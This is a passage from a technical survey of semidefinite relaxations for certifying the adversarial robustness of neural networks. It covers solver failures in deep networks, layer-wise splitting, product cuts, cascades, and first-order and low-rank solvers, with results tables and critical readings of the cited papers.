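A neuron with a tiny upper bound u on its output can still make the interior very thin. In the averaging picture of the SDP, an output between 0 and u has a variance of at most u²/4, and the smallest eigenvalue of P cannot exceed that variance. With u = 10⁻⁴, this eigenvalue is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, close to the average measured at eight layers. A deeper network has more neurons, so it is more likely to contain one with such a small bound.

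The study also proves that the smallest eigenvalue is at most the squared length of any neuron's vector of incoming weights and bias, multiplied by a factor of at least 1. For this bound to explain an eigenvalue of 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, some neuron would need a weight vector shorter than 0.00006. Short weight vectors are unlikely to be the main cause, because rescaling the network to remove them did not help.

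Removing constraints did not identify a single cause either. The average smallest eigenvalue still fell more than tenfold for every two layers, up to ten layers, after removing either the ReLU equations or the bounds on hidden neurons.

#### Five remedies

The study tried five changes to the SDP:

- ε-SDP allows each ReLU equation an error of up to 0.01.
- LeakySDP replaces the ReLU constraints with looser ones based on a function that has a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs.
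- D-Scale rescales the matrix by the upper bounds on the neurons.
- W-Scale rescales each layer so that its shortest weight vector has length 1, and corrects for this in the last layer.
- B-Remove deletes the quadratic bounds on hidden neurons.

This experiment used 28 × 28 MNIST images and the standard double-precision version of SDPA. A run counted as a success if the gap between the primal and dual values fell below 10⁻⁶. The table shows the success rates, including those of LayerSDP, an earlier relaxation that uses the layer structure and adds LP constraints. On networks with up to six layers, every method solved at least 98% of the problems.

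| Layers | Basic SDP | LayerSDP | ε-SDP | LeakySDP | D-Scale | W-Scale | B-Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

The basic SDP failed on 41% of the problems. B-Remove solved 88% of those, which matches the overall success rate reported for the study's methods.

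The study concludes that the bounds on hidden neurons are harmful and that earlier papers adopted them from LP verification without good reason. But Raghunathan and colleagues had a reason to use them, because they could certify fewer than 10% of their test images without them. The study found that B-Remove lost little tightness, but it compared average optimal values only on problems that every method had solved, and few of those can have had ten or more layers. Its networks also had only 20 neurons per layer. B-Remove clearly makes the SDP easier to solve, but it may not prove much about a wider network.

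Majumdar and colleagues describe another remedy, facial reduction, which rewrites a degenerate SDP with a smaller matrix. The simplest case is deleting an inactive neuron's row and column. Facial reduction cut the computation time for a model of a walking robot by a factor of about 60. The 2025 study did not try it, because finding the smaller matrix can require solving more SDPs, which may also have numerical problems.

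#### Strict feasibility or cost?

Limits on time and memory can't explain the failures at ten layers. With 5 × 5 images, those networks have at most 225 neurons, so the linear system of the basic SDP takes up less than 7 megabytes. The extra precision slowed the runs, but the failures also appeared in double precision.

It is harder to show that lost feasibility explains why semidefinite verification has stayed on small networks. Most of the networks in earlier work were shallow. The 2025 study tested four networks from that literature, each with 100 neurons per layer, on one problem each, and reported smallest eigenvalues "at or near zero" for all of them. But two of the three two-layer networks had positive values, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, which are larger than the average for the two-layer networks on which the solver almost never failed. The third had −1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the nine-layer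 network had −1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Only the nine-layer result fits the claim about depth, and it comes from a single run in double precision.

A failed run may also still yield a proof of robustness, because a verifier can stop at any feasible dual point with a non-negative value. The feasible set of the basic SDP is bounded, so by a standard theorem its dual has strictly feasible points and the best dual value equals the primal optimum. When the primal problem has no interior, the dual variables may have to grow without limit to reach that value, which causes numerical trouble. The study counted a run as successful only if the gap closed, so its failure rates don't show how many failed runs could still have proved robustness.

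All these rates come from SDPA. SeDuMi and MOSEK might finish more often because, according to Zhang and Lavaei, they embed the SDP in a larger problem that always has interior points. In the study's trials of MOSEK, however, solutions violated equality constraints by around 10⁻⁶, and one solver setting may permit negative eigenvalues. A bound from such a solution needs correcting before it can serve as a proof.

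The size of the linear system is probably what limits wide, shallow networks, since it becomes too large while the relaxation is still strictly feasible. For narrow networks with ten or more layers, the solver can fail even when the system fits easily in memory, probably because the relaxation loses strict feasibility.

### Does semidefinite bounding fail beyond tens of neurons?

The claim is wrong by more than a factor of ten for the basic relaxation, which Raghunathan and colleagues solved with an off-the-shelf solver for 1,284 neurons, 500 of them hidden. The undivided SDP can be solved, though sometimes very slowly. It took 6,717 and 48,817 seconds per image on two MNIST networks. At the slower rate, a thousand images would take about a year and a half on one machine.

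If the relaxation has a constraint on every pair of variables, a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can store a dense system for about 300 neurons, or about 150 if the relaxation splits each neuron into two parts. Zhang and colleagues' solver failed at close to 150 neurons.

The claim does hold for the dense second-order moment relaxation. Its linear system takes up 13 gigabytes of memory at n = 29 and 122 gigabytes at n = 39, so even a large workstation cannot solve it for many more than 40 neurons.

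All these limits apply to a single SDP, and a verifier may need to solve many. If the 25 minutes per image in the 2018 experiments covered nine rival classes, each SDP took just under 3 minutes. Computing semidefinite pre-activation bounds for the second and third hidden layers of the 200-100-50 network would add 300 SDPs. These would be somewhat smaller than the margin problems, but at 3 minutes each they would take 15 hours per image.

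## Splitting and shrinking the semidefinite relaxation

The basic SDP relaxation uses one matrix with a row for every neuron, and the verifier solves a separate SDP for every rival class. Much of this work is unnecessary in a deep network. Each layer depends only on the layer before it, so a verifier can split the matrix into smaller ones. It can also remove neurons whose state is already known, combine the rival classes into one SDP, or first try a relaxation that takes less computation.

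### One matrix for each pair of layers

Take a network with four layers of neurons, $x_0$ (the inputs), $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Leaving out the row and column for the constant 1, the matrix of the basic relaxation has the blocks

$$\begin{pmatrix} P_{00} & P_{01} & ? & ? \\ P_{10} & P_{11} & P_{12} & ? \\ ? & P_{21} & P_{22} & P_{23} \\ ? & ? & P_{32} & P_{33} \end{pmatrix},$$

where $P_{01}$ holds the products of neurons in $x_0$ with neurons in $x_1$, and so on. The ReLU equation for a neuron in $x_2$ multiplies that neuron by itself and by neurons in $x_1$, but never by neurons in $x_0$. The blocks marked "?" therefore appear in no constraint except $P \succeq 0$. The solver doesn't need their values, as long as some values exist that make P positive semidefinite.

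Such values exist exactly when the three smaller matrices for $(1, x_0, x_1)$, $(1, x_1, x_2)$ and $(1, x_2, x_3)$ are all positive semidefinite and neighbouring matrices agree on the entries they share. For example, the first two must contain the same averages for $x_1$ and for the products of its neurons.

The averaging picture of the SDP shows why this is enough. Each small matrix gives the means and mean products of two layers under some normal distribution. We can draw $x_0$ and $x_1$ from the first distribution. The second has the same averages for $x_1$, so we can draw $x_2$ from it given the value of $x_1$, and then draw $x_3$ from the third given $x_2$. The mean products over the whole chain fill in the missing blocks. For example, if each layer has one neuron with mean 0 and mean square 1, and neighbouring neurons have a mean product of 0.8, then the mean of $x_0x_2$ is $0.8 \times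 0.8 = 0.64$.

This is a case of chordal decomposition. The problem is represented by a graph with one node per variable and an edge between two variables whenever a constraint uses their product. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours on the cycle. If it is, the small matrices correspond to the maximal cliques, which are groups of nodes that all share edges with each other and to which no other node can be added. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou, 2021) credits the underlying theorem to a 1984 paper by Grone and colleagues.

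Adding edges can make a non-chordal graph chordal. Finding the fewest edges needed is NP-complete, but a verifier rarely has to search for them, because the cliques follow from the network's layers.

A dual version of the theorem applies when the sparse matrix itself must be positive semidefinite. Such a matrix is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each non-zero on only one clique. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) applies this to DeepSDP, the relaxation from robust control, after adding edges to make its sparsity pattern chordal. It proves that the split problem is feasible if and only if DeepSDP is, so splitting does not loosen the relaxation.

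### Smaller matrices, more constraints

For L layers of width w, the split replaces one matrix of order about Lw with about L matrices of order 2w. The number of operations needed to factor them then scales as $8Lw^3$ instead of $L^3w^3$, a reduction by a factor of about $L^2/8$. With four layers of 100 neurons, one matrix of order 401 becomes three of order 201, which reduces the work by a factor of 2.6. With 16 layers of the same width, the factor is more than 30.

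The saving is smaller for image classifiers because their input layer is wide. In a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, the first pair of layers still needs a matrix of order 885, and the saving is about fivefold.

The matrices also have to agree on their overlaps, which takes

$$\frac{w(w+3)}{2}$$

equality constraints for each shared layer. In the four-layer example, that adds 10,300 constraints to the original 1,201. An interior-point method solves a linear system with one row per constraint, so the split makes this system much larger.

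Two constraints in the new system interact only if they involve the same small matrix, so the system is no longer completely dense and a solver can work through it one layer at a time, as it does for an LP. But each overlap still contributes a dense block with about $w^2/2$ rows, and factoring that block takes on the order of $w^6$ operations. Storing a block takes 0.2 gigabytes at w = 100 and 2 terabytes at w = 1,000.

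Zheng and colleagues say that most established general-purpose solvers can't handle problems with matrices of order above a few hundred and more than a few thousand constraints on a regular computer. Splitting reduces the matrix order but can raise the number of constraints far above a few thousand. It therefore suits deep, narrow networks better than wide ones, unless the verifier can remove many neurons first. Halving the number of neurons in each layer reduces the work on the overlap blocks by a factor of about 64.

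### Constraints that break the pattern

The split loses no tightness as long as each constraint involves only two adjacent layers. The margin also meets this condition, because it depends only on the last hidden layer.

If the relaxation also constrained the product of $x_0$ and $x_3$, matrices for adjacent layers would no longer be enough, because the four layers would form a cycle without a shortcut. Suppose each layer has one neuron with mean square 1, the mean products of adjacent layers are all 1, and the mean product of $x_0$ and $x_3$ is −1. Each pair on its own has a valid matrix, but the first three products force all four neurons to be equal, which contradicts the last one. To rule this out, the verifier has to add a shortcut and use matrices for three layers at a time. Connections that skip layers cause the same problem. If the relaxation has a constraint on every pair of neurons,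 the only clique is the whole network.

*Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) leaves out slope constraints for this reason. These constraints limit how much the outputs of two ReLUs can differ, given the difference between their inputs. There is one for every pair of neurons, and most pairs in a deep network are not in adjacent layers.

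Their own method multiplies each constraint by a polynomial in the neurons of the two layers it connects, then searches for multipliers that prove the bound. With the simplest multipliers, the bounds are as tight as DeepSDP's. With quadratic multipliers, the method corresponds to the second-order moment relaxation, applied to one pair of layers at a time. For a network with two inputs and eight layers of eight neurons, the dense second-order matrix would have order 2,278, while the matrix for a pair of layers has order 153. On a network of this size, the quadratic multipliers gave nearly exact output bounds.

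At second order, however, splitting can make the relaxation looser. The dense relaxation also multiplies constraints by products of neurons in distant layers, and the split version can't represent those products.

All the test networks had random weights, and most were very small. Newton and Papachristodoulou increased the network size until a run took more than 1,000 seconds on a four-core machine. With 100 layers, their earlier method, which does not exploit sparsity, exceeded that limit after two neurons per layer. The sparse method with simple multipliers could handle wider layers than DeepSDP, but with quadratic multipliers it scaled poorly at eight neurons per layer.

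### Layer-based SDPs and product cuts

Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, split the basic SDP relaxation by layers and added the upper line of the triangle for each neuron. The split alone does not change the bound, so the resulting relaxation, known as LayerSDP, is at least as tight as the basic one.

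The bound is still loose in deep networks, because P ⪰ 0 limits the products of different neurons only indirectly. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) adds linear constraints, mainly McCormick inequalities, that limit these products directly. The constraints preserve the layer pattern as long as the two neurons in each product are in the same layer or in adjacent layers, because one of the small matrices then already contains the product.

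The drawback is the number of cuts. A pair of layers with 100 neurons each has 49,800 of them, and every cut adds a row to the linear system. Lan and colleagues use only some of the 30,000 that link one layer to the next. For each neuron, they start with the inputs with the largest weights. They solve the SDP with 10% of the cuts and try again with 20% if the bound is still negative. On small random networks, the first 20% gave most of the improvement, while later cuts added a lot of running time and tightened the bound only slightly.

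The next table shows the share of 100 images of digits that each relaxation certified and the solver time per image. The attack column gives an upper limit on the share any method could certify. The 6×100 and 9×100 networks have five and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

| Network | Attack | Basic SDP | LayerSDP | LayerSDP with product cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 200, 100 and 50, adversarial | 94% | 82% (12,079 s) | 91% (2,164 s) | 94% (3,622 s) |
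| One layer of 500, LP-trained | 80% | 80% (50,733 s) | 80% (145 s) | 80% (159 s) |
| One layer of 500, SDP-trained | 84% | 80% (43,156 s) | 84% (4,373 s) | 84% (11,141 s) |
| 6×100 | 91% | – (6,760 s) | 75% (1,900 s) | 90% (3,297 s) |
| 9×100 | 86% | – (11,899 s) | 35% (7,119 s) | 70% (10,800 s) |

The cuts made the biggest difference on the deepest network, where they doubled the certified share for about 50% more time. Good pre-activation bounds also helped. The percentages for the two LayerSDP columns use bounds from symbolic interval propagation. With plain interval arithmetic, the two methods certified only 22% and 56% on 9×100. (The times come from five images per network and use the interval bounds.)

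β-CROWN reached 69.9% on 6×100 and 62.0% on 9×100 in its 2021 paper. On the deeper network, it was well ahead of LayerSDP but behind LayerSDP with product cuts. Its percentages aren't whole numbers, so they can't come from the same 100 images, and small differences mean little.

The times don't isolate the effect of splitting. Two of the networks have only one hidden layer, and so only one pair of layers, which leaves nothing to split. Yet the time on the LP-trained network fell by a factor of 350. LayerSDP also removes inactive neurons, but the 784 inputs remain, so this can shrink the matrix only from order 1,285 to 785. Even if the time grows like the fourth power of the order, that explains a factor of only about 7. The two programs probably also passed the problem to the solver in different forms. On 6×100 and 9×100, where splitting applies, LayerSDP was only 3.6 and 1.7 times as fast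 as the basic SDP.

Lan and colleagues' version of LayerSDP was also slower than Batten and colleagues' original. The original used SparseCoLO, a conversion tool that balances matrix size against the number of equality constraints.

The abstract of the 2022 paper also reports an improvement from 0% to 82% on networks of about 10,000 neurons. Both figures are for a network with layers of 1,024 neurons, and the 0% is the result of an LP. But in the same paper, interval propagation certifies 80% on this network, so the product cuts gained two percentage points over it and took 98 minutes per image.

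In a 2023 follow-up, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio instead add a nonlinear constraint and handle it by solving a sequence of layer-based SDPs. They prove that the resulting bound is tighter than earlier SDP bounds, but each query requires solving several SDPs.

### Removing stable neurons

With a single large matrix, a verifier can eliminate stable neurons by substitution without losing tightness. But in a split relaxation, replacing an active neuron with a linear function of the previous layer creates products that none of the small matrices contain. Suppose u is an active neuron in $x_1$ and z is an unstable neuron in $x_2$. The ReLU equation for z contains the product zu. Replacing u with a function of $x_0$ turns this into products of z with the inputs, which are two layers away.

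*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) uses McCormick inequalities to bound these products. Each affected ReLU equation becomes four inequalities, which makes the relaxation looser but the matrices smaller. On a 9×100 network, removing active neurons cut the running time of LayerSDP with product cuts by more than half. It cut the running time of LayerSDP alone by over 40% when there were at least twice as many active neurons as unstable ones. The bound also loosened less when more neurons were stable.

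This could be useful in branch and bound, where every split makes more neurons stable, so the SDPs would get smaller further down the tree. Boyer and colleagues suggest this but have not tried it.

### One SDP for all rival classes

Boyer and colleagues also replace the separate SDPs for the rival classes with a single one. They give each rival class j a binary variable $\beta_j$ and minimise

$$f_{i^*}(x) - \sum_j \beta_j f_j(x), \qquad \sum_j \beta_j = 1, \quad \beta_j \in \{0, 1\}.$$

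At the minimum, β is 1 for the class with the smallest margin, so the minimum equals that margin. The variables β are added only to the matrix for the last two hidden layers, which preserves the layer pattern. Extra cuts tighten the relaxation of the products of β with the neurons and logits.

The relaxation of the combined problem can be looser than the relaxations of the separate problems. The solver can spread β over several classes, like a probability distribution. The matrix contains products of β with one neuron but not with two, so the ReLU equations have to hold only on average over the classes, not for each class. With the same constraints on the neurons, the combined bound cannot be better than the worst of the separate bounds. However, solving only one SDP leaves more compute for product cuts.

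The experiments used MOSEK on a 64-core machine with 264 gigabytes of memory. The first two networks classify digits, and the third classifies small photographs from CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. The table shows how many of the correctly classified images each method certified and the mean total time per image across all classes.

| Network | One SDP for all classes | LayerSDP | LayerSDP with 10% of product cuts | Basic SDP |
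|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100, ε = 0.026 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) | – (6,717 s) |
| 9×200, ε = 0.015 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) | – (48,817 s) |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.001 | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | – (72,136 s) | – (92,776 s) | Solver failed |

On 9×100, the new method used all the product cuts but certified 16 fewer images than LayerSDP and took more than ten times as long. On 9×200, it used 60% of the cuts and certified 15 more images than LayerSDP, but took 5.6 times as long.

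The method looks much better on CIFAR-100, where it was about 34 times as fast as LayerSDP, but the LayerSDP time comes from a single image. There are also no certification rates for the other methods on this network, and the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly.

LayerSDP solves one SDP per rival class, so its running time should grow linearly with the number of classes, although Boyer and colleagues write that it "grows exponentially". Going from 9 rivals to 99 multiplies the number of SDPs by 11. The running time rose about 80-fold from the 9×200 network to the CIFAR-100 network, but the networks also differ in other ways. For example, a CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 inputs, while a digit image has 784.

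A combined SDP is still faster than separate ones when there are enough classes. On 9×100, LayerSDP took about 62 seconds per rival class, so the combined SDP took as long as 95 separate ones. On 9×200, it took as long as 50. The combined SDP should be faster above roughly these numbers of rival classes, assuming that it doesn't slow down as classes are added. Boyer and colleagues tested this assumption on networks with 5 to 67 classes and found that the combined SDP's running time stayed stable, while the time for separate SDPs rose steeply.

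The 10% product cuts certified no additional images on either digit network, although they had doubled the certified share on 9×100 in the 2022 experiments. Boyer and colleagues retrained the networks and took their pre-activation bounds from α,β-CROWN, which may have left less for the cuts to improve. They do not report how many images α,β-CROWN could certify alone, so the table doesn't show whether the SDPs were worth solving.

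### Trying a cheaper relaxation first

A verifier can also skip the SDPs for any image that a faster method certifies. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) first compute an LP-based bound and solve the basic SDP relaxation only if that bound doesn't certify the image. They tested this on the two digit classifiers with 500 hidden neurons from the 2018 experiments, one trained with an SDP-based method and the other with an LP-based one.

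They don't report the number of SDPs, but the share of images that the LP certifies gives the reduction.

| ε | SDP-trained: LP | SDP-trained: SDP | SDP-trained: cascade | LP-trained: LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 78% |

At ε = 0.1, the cascade avoids the SDPs for 42% of the images on one network and 82% on the other. At larger radii, the reduction on the SDP-trained network is only 14%. The cascade can also certify images that the SDP misses. At ε = 0.25, the two methods certified no images in common on the SDP-trained network. Maleki and colleagues say the SDP solver often fails to converge on some inputs.

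The reported running times fall by the same percentages, from 329 minutes per image to 191 and 59 minutes at ε = 0.1. They almost exactly equal the SDP time multiplied by the share of images the LP can't certify, so they are probably calculated rather than measured. If so, the calculation assumes that those images take no longer than average. The SDP results for the two networks are also identical at all four radii, including the running times to a hundredth of a minute, which suggests that the paper reused one network's figures for the other.

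The paper's headline saving of about 90% is for the LP-trained network and includes the effect of first solving an SDP with fewer constraints. The extra step wastes time if the smaller SDP fails. On the SDP-trained network at ε = 0.25, solving the SDPs in steps took 206 minutes per image instead of 156, a 32% increase that the paper lists as a speedup.

A cascade could save more computation by treating each rival class separately. If the LP rules out seven of nine rivals, only two SDPs remain to be solved. The procedure of Maleki and colleagues instead sends the whole image to the SDP solver.

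They report running times of about 35 minutes per rival class for the same relaxation on a six-core CPU, so the 25 minutes in the 2018 experiments may have been the time for one class, not for all nine. In that case, the 300 additional SDPs for the pre-activation bounds of the 200-100-50 network would take up to five days per image instead of 15 hours.

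## Semidefinite bounds without interior-point methods

Splitting the matrix changes the interior-point solver's linear system, but the solver still has to build and factor it at every iteration. A verifier can avoid that system by searching for good dual variables with gradient steps, storing the matrix as a product of two thin ones, or using a semidefinite argument only to improve bound propagation. The solutions are usually less accurate than those of an interior-point method, so the verifier uses weak duality to turn them into proofs.

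### A bound from any set of prices

Take the two-neuron layer again with ε = 1, and let the margin be $f = 2.5 - z_1 - z_2$. Put a price of μ on both ReLU equations, (1 + μ)/2 on $x_1^2 \le 1$ and μ/2 on $x_2^2 \le 1$. Adding the priced constraints to the margin gives a function called the Lagrangian. Completing the squares turns it into

$$\tfrac32 - \mu - \tfrac{1}{2\mu} \;+\; \mu\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(z_i - \tfrac12 y_i - \tfrac{1}{2\mu}\right)^2 + \tfrac12(x_1 - 1)^2,$$

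where $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. On a real run of the network, the priced constraints add nothing positive, so the margin is at least as large as the Lagrangian. The squares are never negative, so

$$f \;\ge\; \tfrac32 - \mu - \tfrac{1}{2\mu}.$$

The best choice, μ = 1/√2, gives 0.086, the bound from the basic SDP relaxation. But any μ between 0.5 and 1 proves robustness, so a solver could stop anywhere in that range.

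In a larger network, the prices partway through a run rarely leave a constant plus squares. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, by Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), repairs the bound with an eigenvalue. First rescale every neuron so that its bounds become −1 and 1. With v = (1, x), where x contains all the neuron values, the Lagrangian for prices λ ≥ 0 has the form

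$$c(\lambda) + \tfrac12 v^\top M(\lambda)\,v.$$

Every entry of v lies between −1 and 1. So for any non-negative numbers $\kappa_0, \dots, \kappa_n$, adding $\kappa_i$ to the i-th diagonal entry of M raises $v^\top M v$ by at most $\sum_i \kappa_i$. The new quadratic form is at least its smallest eigenvalue times $\|v\|^2$, and $\|v\|^2$ is at most n + 1. Together these facts give

$$p^* \;\ge\; c(\lambda) - \tfrac12\sum_i \kappa_i + \tfrac{n+1}{2}\,\min\big(0,\; \mathrm{eig}_{\min}(M(\lambda) + \mathrm{diag}(\kappa))\big).$$

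The bound is valid for every λ ≥ 0 and κ ≥ 0, so the verifier can stop after any step. Dathathri and colleagues prove that the best bound of this eigenvalue form equals the optimum of the basic SDP relaxation.

The factor n + 1 magnifies small errors in large networks. With 10,000 neurons, a smallest eigenvalue of −0.0001 lowers the bound by 0.5.

### Gradient steps from forward and backward passes

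To improve the bound, the solver uses the rate at which the smallest eigenvalue changes with the Lagrange multipliers. Let v now be a unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue. M depends linearly on the multipliers, so raising the multiplier of constraint i changes the eigenvalue at the rate $v^\top M_i v$, where $M_i$ is that constraint's matrix. If several eigenvectors share the smallest eigenvalue, the bound is not differentiable there, and any of these eigenvectors gives a valid subgradient. After each step, the solver sets negative multipliers to zero.

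The Lanczos algorithm can approximate v using only products of the matrix with vectors. Apart from the row and column for the constant 1, the non-zero entries of M lie on the diagonal or link adjacent layers, and those linking layers come directly from the weights. Computing each product therefore requires multiplying by every weight matrix and its transpose, which takes about as much work as a few forward and backward passes through the network. Ordinary deep-learning software can do this by automatic differentiation on a GPU without building M.

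With k Lanczos iterations, the solver stores about nk numbers. For n = 10,000 and k = 200, that is 16 megabytes, compared with 12.8 gigabytes for an interior-point system with 4n constraints.

The drawback of subgradient methods is that their standard guarantee needs on the order of 1/δ² steps to reach accuracy δ, so each additional correct digit takes 100 times as many steps. An interior-point method gains a digit in a few iterations. Dathathri and colleagues used adaptive step sizes, which worked better in practice, and capped the number of steps at 15,000 for fully connected networks, 60,000 for convolutional digit classifiers and 150,000 for classifiers of small photographs.

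On one P100 GPU, a query took up to 15 minutes for a fully connected network and up to 3 hours for a convolutional one, although most finished sooner. If each query covers one rival class, an image with nine such classes could take up to 27 hours on the convolutional network.

The method saves little arithmetic on small networks. For the digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, running 15,000 steps, each with 200 Lanczos iterations, takes about 500 billion multiplications in total. An interior-point solver that exploits the product structure of the constraints could need fewer.

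The linear memory figure also excludes the final proof. Lanczos can only overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, so the resulting bound may be too high. Dathathri and colleagues therefore computed every reported bound with an exact eigendecomposition, which needs the full matrix and takes on the order of n³ operations. The exact decomposition took 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for Lanczos. For networks too large for even one exact decomposition, they suggest using known high-probability error bounds for Lanczos.

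### Results from 2020

The table shows the share of 500 test images that each method certified. The attack column gives an upper limit on that share. The perturbation is 0.1 for digits and 2/255 for photographs. None of the training methods was designed to make verification easier.

| Network | Attack | First-order SDP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, layers of 200, 100 and 50 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
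| Digits, two layers of 100 | 84.0% | 79.2% | 33.2% |
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Mix | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

CNN-A has about 10,000 neurons and CNN-B about 20,000, so semidefinite bounds can work on networks with far more than tens of neurons. The headline improvements, from 1% to 88% on digits and from 6% to 40% on photographs, are the rounded results for the two CNN-A networks.

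However, an LP was a weak baseline even in 2020. For the network with two layers of 100, the paper lists a MILP solver's verified accuracy as 34.4%. This seems to be a mix-up, because Salman and colleagues reported 34.37% as the upper bound on that network's robust error. The MILP solver's verified accuracy would then be 65.6%, which is still below 79.2%. Branch and bound has also improved since then. On CNN-B-Adv, Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS certified 51.5% of a different set of images, compared with 32.8% in this paper.

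Dathathri and colleagues compared the first-order solver's bounds with those of the interior-point solver MOSEK for ten images on the small network with layers of 200, 100 and 50. The first-order bounds were worse by 0.10 on average, which is small next to the average gap of 0.80 between MOSEK's bound and the attack's result. Better pre-activation bounds helped more than a more exact solver would have. Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN raised the certified share on this network from 83.0% to 91.2%.

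The bounds get looser on larger networks. The gap to the attack is 13 percentage points for CNN-A-Mix and 31 for CNN-B-Adv, and Dathathri and colleagues found larger gaps in preliminary tests on bigger networks. They could not run MOSEK at this size, so it is unclear whether the relaxation is loose or their own solver had not converged. Slow convergence is a plausible cause because the bound contains a factor of n + 1.

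The method also handles quadratic properties directly, which an LP or MILP can't do without a further approximation. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from a short code. They bounded the squared error of the image when the code changes slightly. Interval propagation verified half of the test cases up to a radius of about 0.01, and the semidefinite bound did so up to about 0.5. Each query took less than 7 hours, and the exact eigendecomposition took 2 hours.

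### Storing the matrix as a thin factor

A second approach keeps the matrix P of the SDP but writes it as

$$P = YY^\top,$$

where Y has n + 1 rows and only r columns. This is known as Burer–Monteiro factorisation. In the geometric picture, row i of Y is the vector of neuron i, now limited to r dimensions. The product $YY^\top$ is always positive semidefinite, so that constraint disappears. For the digit classifier with n = 984, a factor with 10 columns has 9,850 entries, while P has 485,605 distinct ones. In the two-neuron example, two columns are enough because the optimal matrix has rank two.

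The constraints are quadratic in Y, so the problem is no longer convex, and a solver may stop at a local minimum. When r = 1, this is the exact verification problem.

Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, apply this method to the basic SDP relaxation. They point out that lowering r can only raise the minimum, so the rank-r problem is at least as tight as the SDP. But a verifier can't use this extra tightness, because the value at a local minimum may lie above the true margin and so isn't a valid lower bound. A proof has to use the dual, which is the same for every r and can't give a bound above the optimum of the SDP.

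### Certifying a local minimum

A nonlinear solver returns Lagrange multipliers for the constraints along with Y. Chiu and Zhang turn these multipliers into a valid bound using the smallest eigenvalue of the Lagrangian's matrix, as in the first-order method, but with an upper bound on the trace of P in place of n + 1. If the eigenvalue is zero, the dual bound equals the objective value at Y, so Y is optimal for the SDP. If it is negative, the solver can add a column to Y and use the eigenvector to find a direction that lowers the objective. Repeating this until the eigenvalue reaches zero is called the Riemannian staircase.

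This test is reliable only if the Lagrange multipliers at each local minimum are unique. If they aren't, the solver may return multipliers that fail the test even though Y is optimal. The multipliers are guaranteed to be unique when the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent. Chiu and Zhang prove that this condition holds for the basic relaxation as long as the solver doesn't stop at the kink of a ReLU, and they compare this assumption to the one that lets gradient descent train ReLU networks. Under the same assumption, they show that the method reaches a certified optimum of the SDP in polynomial time.

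How many columns are needed? By the Barvinok–Pataki bound, an SDP with m constraints has an optimal matrix whose rank r satisfies

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le m,$$

provided it has an optimum at all. The digit classifier has 1,485 constraints, so r is at most 54.

*Suboptimality bounds for trace-bounded SDPs* (2024) reviews what is known about local minima above and below this limit. Above it, the method reaches any accuracy in polynomial time under a smoothed analysis, which adds small random changes to the problem, but specially constructed SDPs can still have bad stopping points. Below it, a solver can get stuck even if the SDP has an optimal matrix of very low rank. Chiu and Zhang used at most 10 columns, so on a network of this size the general theory would not rule out bad local minima, and each result needs its own certificate.

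### Results with at most ten columns

Chiu and Zhang tested networks from Salman and colleagues' study of the LP barrier, using ℓ2 perturbations. In their main comparison, the low-rank method certified 76.2% of the images on an adversarially trained network. At most 77.4% could be certified, because an attack succeeded on the rest. The LP methods certified 20.9%, and α,β-CROWN certified 67.2% before running out of time. The SDP relaxation was therefore tight enough to certify nearly every image on this network that the attack did not break.

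They describe the running time as comparable to that of the best possible LP relaxation, but a later test by the same two researchers and others is less favourable. In the *SDP-CROWN* experiments (2025), the low-rank method certified 53% of images on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, just below the upper bound of 54% found by adversarial attack, and took about 18 minutes per image. The LP, using the same pre-activation bounds, certified only 9% but took 75 seconds, about a fourteenth of the time. The low-rank method was too slow to run on any of the eight larger networks.

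Even with fewer variables, the general nonlinear solvers that Chiu and Zhang used, such as Knitro, solve a linear system at every iteration. With nr unknowns, a dense factorisation takes on the order of n³r³ operations. Sparsity can reduce this, but at r = 10 the factor r³ alone is 1,000.

### The doubly non-negative relaxation

In an August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues extended the low-rank approach to the tighter doubly non-negative relaxation of the completely positive program. This relaxation requires its matrix to be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries.

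The factor $Y$ has only two columns, which greatly reduces the number of variables, but every entry of $YY^\top$ still needs its own non-negativity constraint.

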